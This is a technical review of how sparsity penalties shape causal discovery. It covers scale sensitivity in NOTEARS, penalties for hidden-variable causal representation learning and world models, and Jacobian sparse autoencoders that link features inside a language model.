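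More generally, minimising squared error recovers the true linear graph from enough data if all the noise variances are equal. Yi, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* that Loh and Bühlmann proved this in 2014. The variances can differ somewhat if the true graph scores clearly better than the next best one. But equal variances are a strong assumption for variables such as temperature, income and blood pressure, because changing one variable's units would make the variances unequal.

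Standard simulations satisfy the assumption by design. They also tend to produce variances that grow from causes to effects, because each variable combines the variation from its causes with its own noise. In a chain with weights of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) introduced a measure of this pattern called varsortability, which is roughly the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. When varsortability is 1, sorting the variables by increasing variance gives a correct causal order.

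Reisach and colleagues turned this into a deliberately simple baseline, which sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it with a lasso. Yi and colleagues tested it on simulated graphs with ten variables, using the structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which a learned graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention. The average distance was 8.4 for the baseline and 40.9 for PC, an established method based on independence tests. On standardised data, the baseline's distance rose to 54.5, while PC's stayed the same. Success on the original data is therefore weak evidence that a method can find causes in data whose variances don't reveal the causal order.

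Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, also showed that the results of NOTEARS depend on the scale of the data, and they concluded that it is not suitable for identifying causal relationships. According to Deng and colleagues, Ng, Huang and Zhang (2024), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, argue that varsortability may not explain the failures on standardised data and point to the score function instead. Yi and colleagues add that Ng and colleagues saw performance fall when noise variances were unequal and suspected that the optimisation was getting stuck in poor local solutions.

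In a causal chain, the noise terms can have equal variance without the variables' own variances increasing along the chain. For example, let X₁ have variance 1, and let X₂ = 3X₁ + e₂ and X₃ = 0.5X₂ + e₃, where both noise terms have variance 1. The three variables then have variances 1, 10 and 3.5, so sorting by variance puts X₃ before X₂. Squared error still favours the correct order, with a total of 3 against 3.05 for the next best order. The method therefore doesn't need increasing variance to work, but the narrow margin suggests that a change of units or a small sample could easily reverse the result.

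### Counting edges

Scoring graphs by likelihood can remove the dependence on units. With Gaussian noise, the negative log-likelihood of an acyclic graph depends on half the logarithm of the product of its residual variances. This product is the same for every graph that reproduces the distribution and larger for every other graph. Changing a variable's units adds the same constant to every graph's score, so the ranking stays the same.

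However, likelihood can't distinguish between the graphs that fit the data. The choice depends on the sparsity penalty, so it matters whether the penalty counts edges or adds up their weights.

*On the role of sparsity and DAG constraints for learning linear DAGs* (Ng, Ghassami and Zhang, 2020) introduced GOLEM, which combines likelihood with an L1 penalty and replaces the strict constraint against loops with a second penalty. Yi and colleagues describe two versions. One allows each variable its own noise variance. The other, which they tested, assumes equal noise variances, so its results still depend on the variables' units.

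Even with the right likelihood, an L1 penalty can choose a graph with too many edges. Let X and Y be independent with variance 1, and let Z = 2X + 2Y + e, where e has variance 1. These two graphs reproduce the distribution exactly:

| Graph | Weights | Edges | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z, Y → Z (true) | 2, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y | 0.22, 0.4, −0.8 | 3 | 1.42 |

Both graphs fit equally well, so a small L1 penalty selects the second. That graph has an extra arrow, and its other two arrows point the wrong way. The true graph has a larger penalty only because its effects are large. This happens without any cancellation, and even though the true graph is the sparsest one that fits.

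Deng and colleagues (2024) replace the L1 penalty with quasi-MCP, a version of the non-convex MC+ penalty. For a weight t, it is

- λ(|t| − t²/2δ) if |t| is less than δ;
- λδ/2 if |t| is δ or more.

Every edge with a weight above δ therefore adds the same penalty. With δ = 0.2, the total penalty in the example is 0.2λ for the true graph and 0.3λ for the wrong one. With δ = 4, the penalty still rises with weight over most of the range of these weights, and the wrong graph again has the smaller penalty.

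Deng and colleagues prove that this works in general for linear models with Gaussian noise. If λ and δ are small enough, the probability that the best-scoring graphs are exactly the sparsest graphs that reproduce the distribution approaches 1 as the sample grows. They set δ below the smallest non-zero weight in any graph that fits, so that every edge in those graphs adds the same penalty. They then make λ so small that the lower penalty from having fewer edges can't make up for a worse fit. Under the causal faithfulness assumption, the best-scoring graphs form the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. Similar theorems cover nonlinear models under further conditions, including that only finitely many parameter settings produce the same distribution.

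They also prove that standardising Gaussian data leaves the best-scoring graphs unchanged, again for small enough λ and δ. How small λ and δ must be depends on the true weights, which an analyst doesn't know.

The first theorem guarantees the sparsest graph, whether or not that graph is causal. In the cancellation example, the sparsest graph is X → Z ← Y, which is wrong. The quasi-MCP penalty fixes a fault in the L1 approximation to the L0 count, but concluding that the sparsest graph is the true one still requires an assumption about the system.

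In Deng and colleagues' simulations, NOTEARS, GOLEM and the related method DAGMA did no better than an empty graph on standardised data. A version of NOTEARS with the new score and penalty still found meaningful structure. Standardisation made little difference to it in 10-variable graphs but somewhat reduced its accuracy in 50-variable graphs. The theorems concern the best possible solution, and Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of finding it in larger graphs.

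### How much data the guarantee needs

A result that assumes unlimited data doesn't show how to set λ for a real sample. If the penalty on edges is too small, the method will add edges that only fit noise. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (Deng, Lee and Aragam, 2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for linear Gaussian models, logistic models for yes-or-no variables and Poisson models for counts.

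With n observations of p variables, they set λ in proportion to 1/√n and δ in proportion to p²/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Besides some regularity conditions, the theorem requires that:

- the smallest non-zero weight in any graph that reproduces the distribution is at least 2δ;
- orders of the variables that can't reproduce the distribution fit worse by at least a fixed amount;
- n grows at least as fast as p⁴, again apart from logarithmic factors.

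Then, with probability at least 1 − 2/(pn), every best-scoring solution puts the variables in an order that matches one of the sparsest graphs. The total squared error in the weights, divided by p, is at most of order p/n, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every absent edge gets a weight of exactly zero.

The third condition is demanding because doubling the number of variables requires about 16 times as many observations. For 50 variables, p⁴ is 6.25 million, though this isn't a literal sample size because the theorem's constants are unspecified. The experiments with logistic models used 5,000 observations for graphs of up to 50 variables, and the method had a lower average structural Hamming distance (SHD) than PC and FGS overall. These results suggest that the method can work with far fewer than p⁴ observations, but the reason isn't clear from the theorem.

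To test whether the method does better than guessing, the 2026 paper also uses negative controls. For each learned graph, Deng and colleagues generated a random graph with the same number of edges and compared both with the true graph. In logistic models with ten variables and about ten true edges, the average SHD was 2.3 for the learned graphs and 16.9 for the random ones. With about 40 true edges, the averages were 16.7 and 33.5. These controls matter because a method can get a fairly low SHD in a sparse system just by returning few edges.

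### Tests with violated assumptions

Yi and colleagues ran more than 70,000 experiments to see how 12 methods perform when their assumptions fail. These are some of the average SHDs for linear methods on graphs with ten variables and about 20 edges. An empty graph would score about 20.

| Data | NOTEARS | GOLEM | PC | Sorting by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 1.5 | 1.4 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
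| Paths that cancel | 2.7 | 2.1 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| Two groups with different noise | 5.5 | 6.5 | 13.8 | 17.9 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Measurement error | 12.5 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Standardised variables | 18.0 | 17.5 | 12.4 | 30.7 |
| Nonlinear effects | 19.0 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 15.6 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that methods like NOTEARS are robust in common situations other than changes of scale. These methods' rank against the others supports this in most tests, but their accuracy often fell sharply. Hidden common causes raised the SHD of NOTEARS from 1.5 to 8.5, and measurement error raised it to 12.5. With nonlinear effects, NOTEARS and GOLEM barely improved on an empty graph, and sorting by variance did better than both.

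Standardisation also made the predicted effects of interventions much less accurate. The average structural intervention distance for NOTEARS rose from 1.8 to 60.5, close to the 64.0 for random graphs.

Cancelling paths have only a small effect, which fits the earlier example, where minimizing squared error recovered all three arrows because the noise variances were equal. Measurement error does more damage because Yi and colleagues made it proportional to each variable's variance. Variables further down the causal order usually have larger variances, so they received more error, and the noise variances were no longer equal.

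Several features of the tests favour NOTEARS and GOLEM. The basic simulation gives every variable the same noise variance. The true weights are between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, as in Zheng and colleagues' simulations, so there are no weak effects to miss. Yi and colleagues also gave each method the settings that worked best on each data set. For the methods with an L1 penalty, this meant choosing among six values of λ from 0.005 to 5. An analyst with real data can't do this, because it requires knowing the true graph. However, the scoring favoured PC by assuming that it had the right direction for any edge it left undirected.

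A nonlinear version of NOTEARS from 2020 is also sensitive to scale. It trains a neural network to predict each variable and defines the entry for an arrow as the overall size of the corresponding partial derivative in the Jacobian. In practice, it calculates the entries from the weights in each network's first layer and applies the L1 penalty to those same weights. On one set of nonlinear simulations, its average SHD rose from 12.4 to 16.1 after standardisation. CAM, which fits a sum of nonlinear functions, scored 4.7 both times, but Yi and colleagues note that the simulated mechanisms matched CAM's assumptions well.

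Real data with a known causal graph are rare, so researchers often use the immune-cell measurements that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. The accepted network for these data has 20 edges. Zheng and colleagues report that, given the same 7,466 observations, NOTEARS returned 16 edges and FGS returned 17, and both graphs had a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 22 from the accepted network.

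An SHD of 22 means that at most 7 of the 16 arrows NOTEARS learned were correct. If none of them had matched an edge in the accepted network, even in reverse, the SHD would have been 36, from 16 deletions and 20 additions. Each correct arrow lowers that total by 2, and each reversed one by 1. A random acyclic graph with 16 edges would have an average SHD of about 27, so NOTEARS probably found some real structure. But at least 9 of its 16 arrows disagreed with the accepted network, and a reader can't tell which ones from the learned matrix.

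## Sparse causal graphs over hidden variables and in world models

The methods in the last section start from measured variables. Often the variables of interest are missing from the data, as when a camera records pixels but not the positions and speeds of objects. Causal representation learning tries to recover these hidden variables and the causal arrows between them from the data. Here a sparsity penalty can affect which variables the method finds, as well as which arrows it keeps.

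### Why hidden variables are not unique

In the usual model, the measurements at time t are xₜ = g(zₜ), where zₜ is a list of hidden variables and g is an unknown invertible function. Each hidden variable depends on noise, delayed causes from earlier time steps and instantaneous causes from the same time step. Since a method has only the measurements as data, it can recode the hidden variables in many ways and adjust g so that the measurements stay the same.

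Take two neighbouring rooms whose temperatures drift around a common average. Each hour, a room keeps 0.7 of its own deviation from that average and picks up 0.2 of its neighbour's, plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance in both rooms. Someone could instead describe the rooms by the sum and the difference of their deviations, each divided by √2:

| Hidden variables | Influence on each variable an hour later | Non-zero entries | Sum of absolute values |
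|---|---|---|---|
| The two temperatures | (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) | 4 | 1.8 |
| Their sum and difference | (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 2 | 1.4 |

Both descriptions fit the recordings equally well, and a preference for sparsity selects the one that uses the sum and the difference. The resulting graph has no arrow between its two variables, although heating one room warms the other. If the real system were two unconnected processes that kept 0.9 and 0.5 of their values, the same preference would give the right answer. Sparsity can therefore identify hidden variables only if something else rules out cases like the two rooms.

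### What the theorems count

*Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) rules them out with data from several settings in which the causal mechanisms differ. *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called IDOL, which uses a single time series and relies on differences between past states.

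Both theorems count the links in a Markov network, an undirected graph that joins two variables if they remain dependent once all the others are known. The number of links can differ from the number of arrows in the causal graph. The chain A → B → C has two arrows and two links. The collider A → B ← C also has two arrows but has three links, because knowing B makes A and C dependent.

The argument first requires the settings or past states to change the distribution of the hidden variables in enough independent ways, which the papers call sufficient changes or sufficient variability. The two rooms don't meet this condition. For a chain of four hidden variables, Zhang and colleagues' version requires at least 12 distributions: two for each variable, one for each of the three links, and one for reference. When the condition holds, every true link has a counterpart in any learned network that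 fits the data, so no such network can have fewer links than the true one.

The theorems then assume that the learned network has the fewest links of all that fit. The learned network must therefore have exactly as many links as the true one, and the two match up to a relabelling of the variables. Zhang and colleagues point out that without this assumption, a graph that connects every hidden variable to every other would be a trivial solution.

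A method can find the right network without fully separating the variables. Zhang and colleagues call B an intimate neighbour of A if B is linked to A and to all of A's other neighbours. In the network A – B – C, B is an intimate neighbour of A because A has no other neighbours, so the learned version of A may be a mixture of A and B. B has no intimate neighbour because A and C are not linked, so the method can recover B up to a change of scale or shape.

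Including other time steps can separate the variables that remain mixed. If yesterday's A affects today's A but has no link to today's B, then today's A has a neighbour that B lacks, so B is no longer A's intimate neighbour. The main form of IDOL's theorem requires that no hidden variable has an intimate neighbour once the previous and next time steps are included. Every variable can then be recovered separately. To recover the causal arrows as well, Li and colleagues add the condition that two variables linked within a time step never have identical sets of delayed causes.

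### What the code penalises

No part of IDOL's code counts links. A neural network estimates each noise term from the current and previous hidden variables, and the training objective includes the penalty

β(‖J_d‖₁ + ‖J_e‖₁).

J_d is the Jacobian of the noise estimates with respect to the previous hidden variables, and J_e is the Jacobian with respect to the current ones. Li and colleagues say that this restricts the Markov network indirectly. Zhang and colleagues put an L1 penalty on a learned matrix of arrows. They say the penalty only approximates the constraint in their theorems, because the number of Markov links is hard to include in gradient-based training.

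The approximation has two weaknesses. An L1 penalty on arrows would be the same for the chain and the collider if their weights were equal, even though the collider has one more Markov link. The penalty also depends on the sizes of the entries, so three weak arrows can have a lower penalty than two strong ones, as in the last section's example.

Unlike a measured variable such as temperature, a hidden variable has no units chosen in advance, so its scale is set during training. If the network doubles the scale of every hidden variable and adjusts g to compensate, every entry in IDOL's two Jacobians halves. This halves the penalty without changing the graph or the fit to the measurements. Some other part of the objective, such as the assumed distribution of the first hidden state, therefore has to fix the scale.

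The L1 term also leaves many small entries that are not exactly zero, so anyone who wants a graph has to pick a threshold. In Li and colleagues' smallest simulation, with three hidden variables, the learned matrix of delayed influences has 2.42, 0.79 and 0.54 on its diagonal and values from 0.04 to 0.35 elsewhere.

### Simulations with known hidden variables

Researchers usually score recovered variables by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They pair each learned variable with a true one and average the absolute correlations, so 1 is a perfect score. IDOL scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on five simulated data sets that met its sparsity condition. On a sixth, with eight hidden variables and dense connections, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.98 on two sparse data sets of the same size. This drop is good evidence that the method depends on sparsity in the system.

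The comparison with other methods is weaker evidence. Two of those methods require information about which variables someone intervened on or which measurements belong together, and Li and colleagues gave them random values instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two graphs with four hidden variables. They report that the penalised matrix kept only the three true arrows in one of them, a collider with an extra arrow leaving its middle variable. Such small graphs give little idea of how the method would perform with dozens of variables.

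*Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara, 2026) extends this line of work to systems whose noise changes with a recorded label, such as the season or an experimental condition. Its method, iCReN, learns a gate for each possible arrow, a number that multiplies one variable before it enters the network for another. The L1 penalty acts on the gates. A gate of zero makes the corresponding entry of the Jacobian zero, and the method avoids computing Jacobians during training. But a small gate doesn't imply a weak influence. A gate of 0.01 followed by a weight of 100 has the same effect as a gate of 1 followed by a weight of 1, but its penalty is a hundredth as large.

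Their theorem assumes that the learned networks have no more links than the true ones, both within a time step and across time steps. An analyst can't check this assumption because the true number is unknown. An L1 penalty on the gates doesn't guarantee that it holds.

On simulated data with five hidden variables, one version of iCReN reached an MCC of 0.95, against 0.47 for IDOL. This gap is weaker evidence against IDOL than it seems, because the simulations add Gaussian noise whose distribution varies with the label, which iCReN is given and IDOL doesn't use. Yamada and colleagues also note that their variability condition can hold for additive Gaussian noise in cases where IDOL's fails.

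They then removed parts of the training objective. The table shows average F1 scores over ten runs, where 1 means the method found every arrow and added no false ones. The acyclicity penalty comes from NOTEARS.

| Training objective | Instantaneous, 5 variables | Delayed, 5 variables | Instantaneous, 8 variables | Delayed, 8 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| No sparsity penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
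| No acyclicity penalty | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Removing the sparsity penalty raised all four averages, though the results varied so much between runs that the improvement may be due to chance. In these tests, the changing noise seems to have been enough to identify the variables without the L1 term. For each variable, Yamada and colleagues also kept only as many of the highest-scoring causes as the variable really had, so the method did not have to determine the number of causes, which is the task where the penalty should matter most.

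### Features of a language model

IDOL can't handle the thousands of features that researchers extract from language models, because it computes a Jacobian at every training step. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, found that it ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. They replaced its networks with a linear model,

zₜ = Mzₜ + Σ_τ B_τ zₜ₋τ + εₜ,

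in which zₜ lists the features at one token of text. M holds the instantaneous influences and B_τ holds those from τ tokens earlier. The Jacobian can then be read directly from these matrices, and the L1 penalty acts on their entries. On simulated data, the linear model kept an MCC of about 0.9 with up to 1,024 dimensions.

Song and colleagues base their guarantee on IDOL's theorem, which includes a variability condition. A later result by Yamada and colleagues suggests that a linear model with instantaneous influences can't meet this condition. With n hidden variables, the condition requires 2n independent patterns of variation, plus one for each instantaneous link. But if the noise splits into one part that depends only on the present and another that depends only on the past, as in any linear model, there are at most 2n independent patterns. A chain of five variables has four instantaneous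 links, so it needs 14 patterns but can have at most 10. When Yamada and colleagues made their simulated system linear, the F1 score for instantaneous arrows fell from 0.95 to 0.28, while the score for delayed arrows stayed high.

The linear model may have succeeded in simulations because of the assumed noise distribution rather than sparsity. Song and colleagues assume that the noise has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, because rotating independent Gaussian noise of equal variance leaves its distribution unchanged. In the example of the two rooms, Laplace noise would distinguish the temperatures from their sum and difference without any preference for sparsity.

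They next tried the method on real activations from texts with an obvious pattern. American appeal rulings, for example, often begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". They took the strongest relation between two features active in the legal texts and inactive in other texts, and divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all coefficients. This score was 19.95 for legal texts, against 0.54 for a regression on the features of an ordinary SAE. For XML code the scores were 8.63 and 0.94, and for emails 2.66 and 0.74.

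An L1 penalty can raise this score without finding anything new. Suppose a matrix has one coefficient of 1 and 9,999 coefficients of size 0.1, about half of them negative. The coefficient of 1 scores about 10. Soft-thresholding at 0.2 reduces it to 0.8 and sets the rest to zero, so the standard deviation falls to 0.008 and the score rises to 100.

Finally, Song and colleagues trained the model on activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, for 50 million tokens. They present the relations it learned as case studies. One feature for nationalities, such as "Japanese", leads to a feature for the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. A feature for months has an instantaneous link to one for full dates, with a coefficient of only 0.02.

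These relations match familiar patterns in English, but a table of correlations would match them too. The input text is a common cause of the features at different tokens. A feature for "affirmed" may become active because the word "affirmed" is in the input, regardless of the earlier feature for "appeals". To establish that the earlier feature causes the later one in the model, someone would have to switch off the earlier feature and see whether the later one changed.

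### From hidden variables to named measurements

Even a correctly recovered hidden variable arrives without a name. Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, try to name each one by the measurements it affects. They first learn the hidden variables from a time series with two labelled states, such as a folded and an unfolded molecule. They then freeze that part of the model and train an additive decoder,

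x̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ(zⱼ) + b,

in which each hidden variable has its own small network. The influence of variable j on measurement i is |fⱼ(+1)ᵢ − fⱼ(−1)ᵢ|, the change in the prediction when the standardised variable goes from −1 to +1. These numbers form an attribution matrix with one column for each hidden variable.

A short name needs a column with a few large entries, and the choice of penalty matters here. A group penalty charges for the length of a whole column, the square root of its sum of squares, and is useful for removing columns that the model doesn't need. Compare three columns with the same total influence:

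| Influence on four measurements | L1 penalty | Group penalty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.39 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all three columns. The group penalty is lowest for the most diffuse column, because squaring makes one large entry add more to the penalty than several small ones with the same sum. If two decoders fit the data about equally well, a group penalty can therefore favour the one that is harder to interpret.

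Fan and colleagues penalise the entropy of each column instead. They divide the column by its sum, so that the entries resemble probabilities, and add −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ to the objective. The entropy is zero when a single measurement has all the influence. Halving every entry in a column leaves its entropy unchanged, so the penalty doesn't shrink the column as a whole.

The entropy penalty has its own bias toward uneven effects. If a hidden variable affects two measurements equally, the entropy is 0.69. An uneven split of 0.8 and 0.2 lowers it to 0.50, so the penalty favours a difference that doesn't exist. It also has less theoretical support. Fan and colleagues give a finite-sample guarantee for an estimator with a group penalty, but not for the entropy penalty they use.

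Some zeros in the matrix come from the way it measures influence. If a measurement equals z², it has the same value at z = −1 and z = +1, so its influence score is zero. If a measurement equals the product of two independent hidden variables with mean zero, the effect of each variable averages to zero over the other, so an additive decoder gives both an influence of zero. Fan and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also prove that, with independent hidden variables and unlimited data, the best additive decoder finds exactly the measurements that each variable affects when averaged over the others.

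In the main simulation of MOSAIC, six hidden variables drove 27 of 30 measurements, and the other three measurements were pure noise. MOSAIC recovered the hidden variables with an MCC of 0.91. For the three hidden variables that differed most between the two states, 98% of the top three measurements were correct. TDRL, an earlier method with a dense decoder, had an MCC of 0.85 but scored zero on identifying the measurements.

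TDRL scored zero partly because the scoring rule gives no credit when a variable's top three measurements have less than half of its total influence. When Fan and colleagues kept only TDRL's three largest entries, its score rose to 44%. Pruning a dense matrix after training was still much less accurate than training a sparse one.

The names became much less reliable when Fan and colleagues added interactions between hidden variables to the simulation. The score for measurements fell from 98% to 74% at a moderate strength and 54% at the greatest strength, while the MCC fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. Recovering the support also took far more data than recovering the hidden variables. The score was 7% with 50 time points per measurement, 50% with 500, and 83% with 5,000.

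### Links between objects in a world model

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often from the states of the objects in it. In *SPARTAN* (2024), Lei, Schölkopf and Posner build one from a transformer with all-or-nothing attention. For each pair of objects, the model uses their current states to compute the probability of a link, then samples a 1 (link) or a 0 (no link). An object receives information only through its sampled links. Together, the samples form an adjacency matrix that can change from one moment to the next.

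Penalising the links in each layer separately would overlook indirect influence. If B reads from A in the first layer and C reads from B in the second, information about A reaches C although no layer links them. For two layers with adjacency matrices A₁ and A₂, the path matrix is

(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁.

The identity matrix I is included because each object also keeps its own information. The last term counts the two-step paths, and the penalty applies to the total number of paths.

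The argument for reading the surviving paths as causes is that a spurious path adds to the penalty without improving predictions, while leaving out a real one makes predictions worse. This argument holds when each object carries information that no other object has, but it can fail when objects are redundant.

Suppose that a ball bounces off a paddle and that the screen also shows the paddle's shadow, which always moves with it. Let each path cost 0.1. If the model ignores both objects, its prediction error is 1, and if it reads either one, the error is 0:

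| Objects that the ball reads from | Error | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Paddle | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shadow | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0 | 0.2 |

The penalty correctly removes one of the two paths, but nothing in the objective determines which. If the model's estimate of the paddle's position were slightly noisy and raised the error to 0.02, the model would keep the path from the shadow, even though moving the shadow wouldn't affect the ball. Recordings in which the paddle and the shadow sometimes move apart would show which one affects the ball.

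Objects that are only correlated can cause the same mistake. A fixed penalty per path works like an L0 penalty, which in the earlier three-variable example could replace two real causes with one variable that summarised both. A traffic light that predicts the movements of two cars could replace both cars in the same way. Real but weak influences can disappear too, since a path that lowers the error by less than 0.1 doesn't offset its penalty here.

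Simulated scenes reveal these failures only if they include redundant or correlated objects. A low graph error in a game whose objects move independently until they collide would not show whether a method avoids these failures.

### What researchers measured on real data

With real recordings, nobody knows the true hidden variables or the true graph, so researchers have mostly evaluated models by their predictions. Li and colleagues tested IDOL on recordings of people walking, jogging and making other movements, and report forecasts 4% to 34% more accurate than the strongest competing model's on most tasks. This is evidence that the model captures regularities in human movement, but forecast accuracy doesn't show whether the learned arrows match the connections between joints.

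Yamada and colleagues trained iCReN on slow and fast treadmill walking and tested it at a comfortable speed that was absent from the training data. Its average error in predicting body marker positions about two seconds ahead was 107 mm, compared with 113 mm for the next best method. A separate network made these forecasts from the hidden variables alone, without using the learned graph.

In a second test on three-hour humidity forecasts, iCReN had the lowest error of the learned methods in five of eight regions. Repeating the last observed humidity was more accurate than every learned method in four of the eight, though the learned methods were not given humidity readings. Yamada and colleagues say that checking the causal relations on real data would require domain knowledge or interventions.

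Fan and colleagues come closer to such a check by comparing MOSAIC's influence scores with what scientists know about each system. In simulations of a small folding protein, they picked the hidden variable that differed most between states where one segment was folded and states where it was unfolded. Of the 40 measurements this variable influenced most, 30 came from that segment, which supplies 40 of the 132 measurements overall. Sparse principal component analysis, a linear method, got 27 of 40 at its best setting, although two of its components then separated the states almost equally well.

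In data on a folding RNA molecule, the chosen variable mainly influenced the loop at the molecule's tip. When Fan and colleagues instead defined the two states by contacts in the stem, the influence moved to the stem, so the result depends on how the user defines the states. Fan and colleagues describe the association as distributional and not interventional, meaning the variable takes different values in the two states and may be a cause, an effect or a marker of the change.

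Fan and colleagues also applied MOSAIC to four further data sets, three of them real, and in all 12 runs the most influenced measurements came from the group that experts would expect. Two linear methods did equally well on three of the four data sets, so agreement with experts at the group level doesn't require a causal model. The climate data had only 13 time points per measurement, and in simulations with 10 or 25, MOSAIC identified about 4% of the top measurements correctly. They warn against treating the simulated figures as a threshold for other data, but a map that highlights the right part of the Pacific is still weak evidence that any single entry in the matrix is correct.

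## Sparse connections between the features of a language model

A graph of language-model features learned from recorded activations, such as Song and colleagues', can't show whether one feature drives another or both respond to the same text. But researchers who have a model's weights can also calculate how its features depend on one another. Jacobian SAEs do this with derivatives of the model's computation. CircuitLasso, a faster method, instead uses regression on recorded activations, with the order of the model's layers setting the direction of every arrow in its graph.

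### Links from derivatives

An ordinary SAE activates only a few features at a time, but each feature may still depend on many earlier ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tries to make these dependencies sparse too, across a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. An MLP multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons.

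One SAE describes the MLP's input x, and another describes its output y. For each token, both keep their k largest feature activations and set the rest to zero, so the activations need no L1 penalty. The two SAEs train together to minimise

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|.

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the reconstructions. J is the Jacobian, and Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output feature i changes with input feature j when the input features are decoded, passed through the MLP and encoded again.

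With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobian would have about a trillion entries. But only k features are active on each side for any one token, and every entry that involves an inactive feature is zero. With k = 32, this leaves a block of 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token, instead of about a billion. For MLPs like those in the Pythia models, a family of small open language models, the block is a product of known matrices:

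J = (W_enc W₂) φ′(z) (W₁ W_dec).

W_dec holds the decoder vectors of the active input features, and W_enc holds the encoder vectors of the active output features. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, and φ′(z) is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function. With this shortcut, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

The penalty makes entries inside the block small but never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count the entries above a threshold such as 0.01. On Pythia-410m, the best trade-off was near λ = 0.5. At that value, the Jacobian was far sparser than with ordinary SAEs, and the model predicted text only slightly worse when the reconstructions replaced its activations. The features' automated interpretability scores stayed about the same.

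If a hidden variable has no fixed scale, a method can lower an L1 penalty just by changing the variable's units, as IDOL could. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. They also checked, on a smaller Pythia model, that the penalty did more than shrink all the entries together. Measures that depend on every entry fell, while those dominated by the largest entries stayed roughly constant.

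One of the strongest links in Pythia-410m, with an entry of about 0.39, joins an input feature and an output feature that both activate just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't". The link is easy to describe, but it may only mean that the MLP passes on a concept it receives. Farnik and colleagues consider such pairs subtle to interpret and leave the problem to later work.

### Small derivatives and large changes

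As with input gradients, a feature might have a large influence even when its Jacobian entry is near zero. To test this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an active input feature, whose median activation was 2.5, and measured the change in an output feature. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs on Pythia-410m, the Jacobian entry predicted the size of the change almost exactly. Of 10,000 sampled relationships between an input and an output feature, 88% were linear, and another 10% were zero up to a threshold and linear above it.

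Most of the exceptions had a near-zero entry but a large change. In these cases the input feature was usually just above the value at which the output feature switches on, so subtracting 1 switched the output feature off.

Only 2.3% of pairs are exceptions, but with 1,024 pairs per token, that is about 24 exceptions per token, and a sparse Jacobian has few large entries. Most of the accurate predictions are probably for pairs in which both the entry and the change are close to zero. A reader who assumes that every near-zero entry means no connection could therefore overlook a sizeable share of the strong influences.

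The test is an intervention, but only on the MLP as the two SAEs represent it, which leaves out whatever the input SAE fails to reconstruct. It also measures effects only at the MLP's output, so it doesn't show whether a link affects the text the model produces.

### What the penalty contributes

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the penalty can only choose the coordinates. For a layer without a nonlinear function, some choice always gives perfectly sparse connections. Suppose that

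y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

All four links are non-zero. As with the two rooms' temperatures in the last section, we can remove links by switching to the sum and difference, u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The layer then has only two links, y₁ = √2u₁ and y₂ = √2u₂. The singular value decomposition, a standard result in linear algebra, gives such coordinates for any matrix, even one of random numbers.

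A Jacobian SAE can't always use this solution because it must also describe each token with few active features. If x₁ is active and x₂ is zero, u₁ and u₂ are both active, so the new coordinates have fewer links but more active features. The network and its data determine how far a pair of SAEs can reduce the number of links and active features at the same time.

Farnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a transformer with its weights reset to random values. The Jacobian was sparser for the trained model, both with ordinary SAEs and with the penalty, and the penalty had a larger effect on the trained model. This result is more informative than the interpretability scores of ordinary SAEs, which earlier work had found to be about as high for random transformers as for trained ones.

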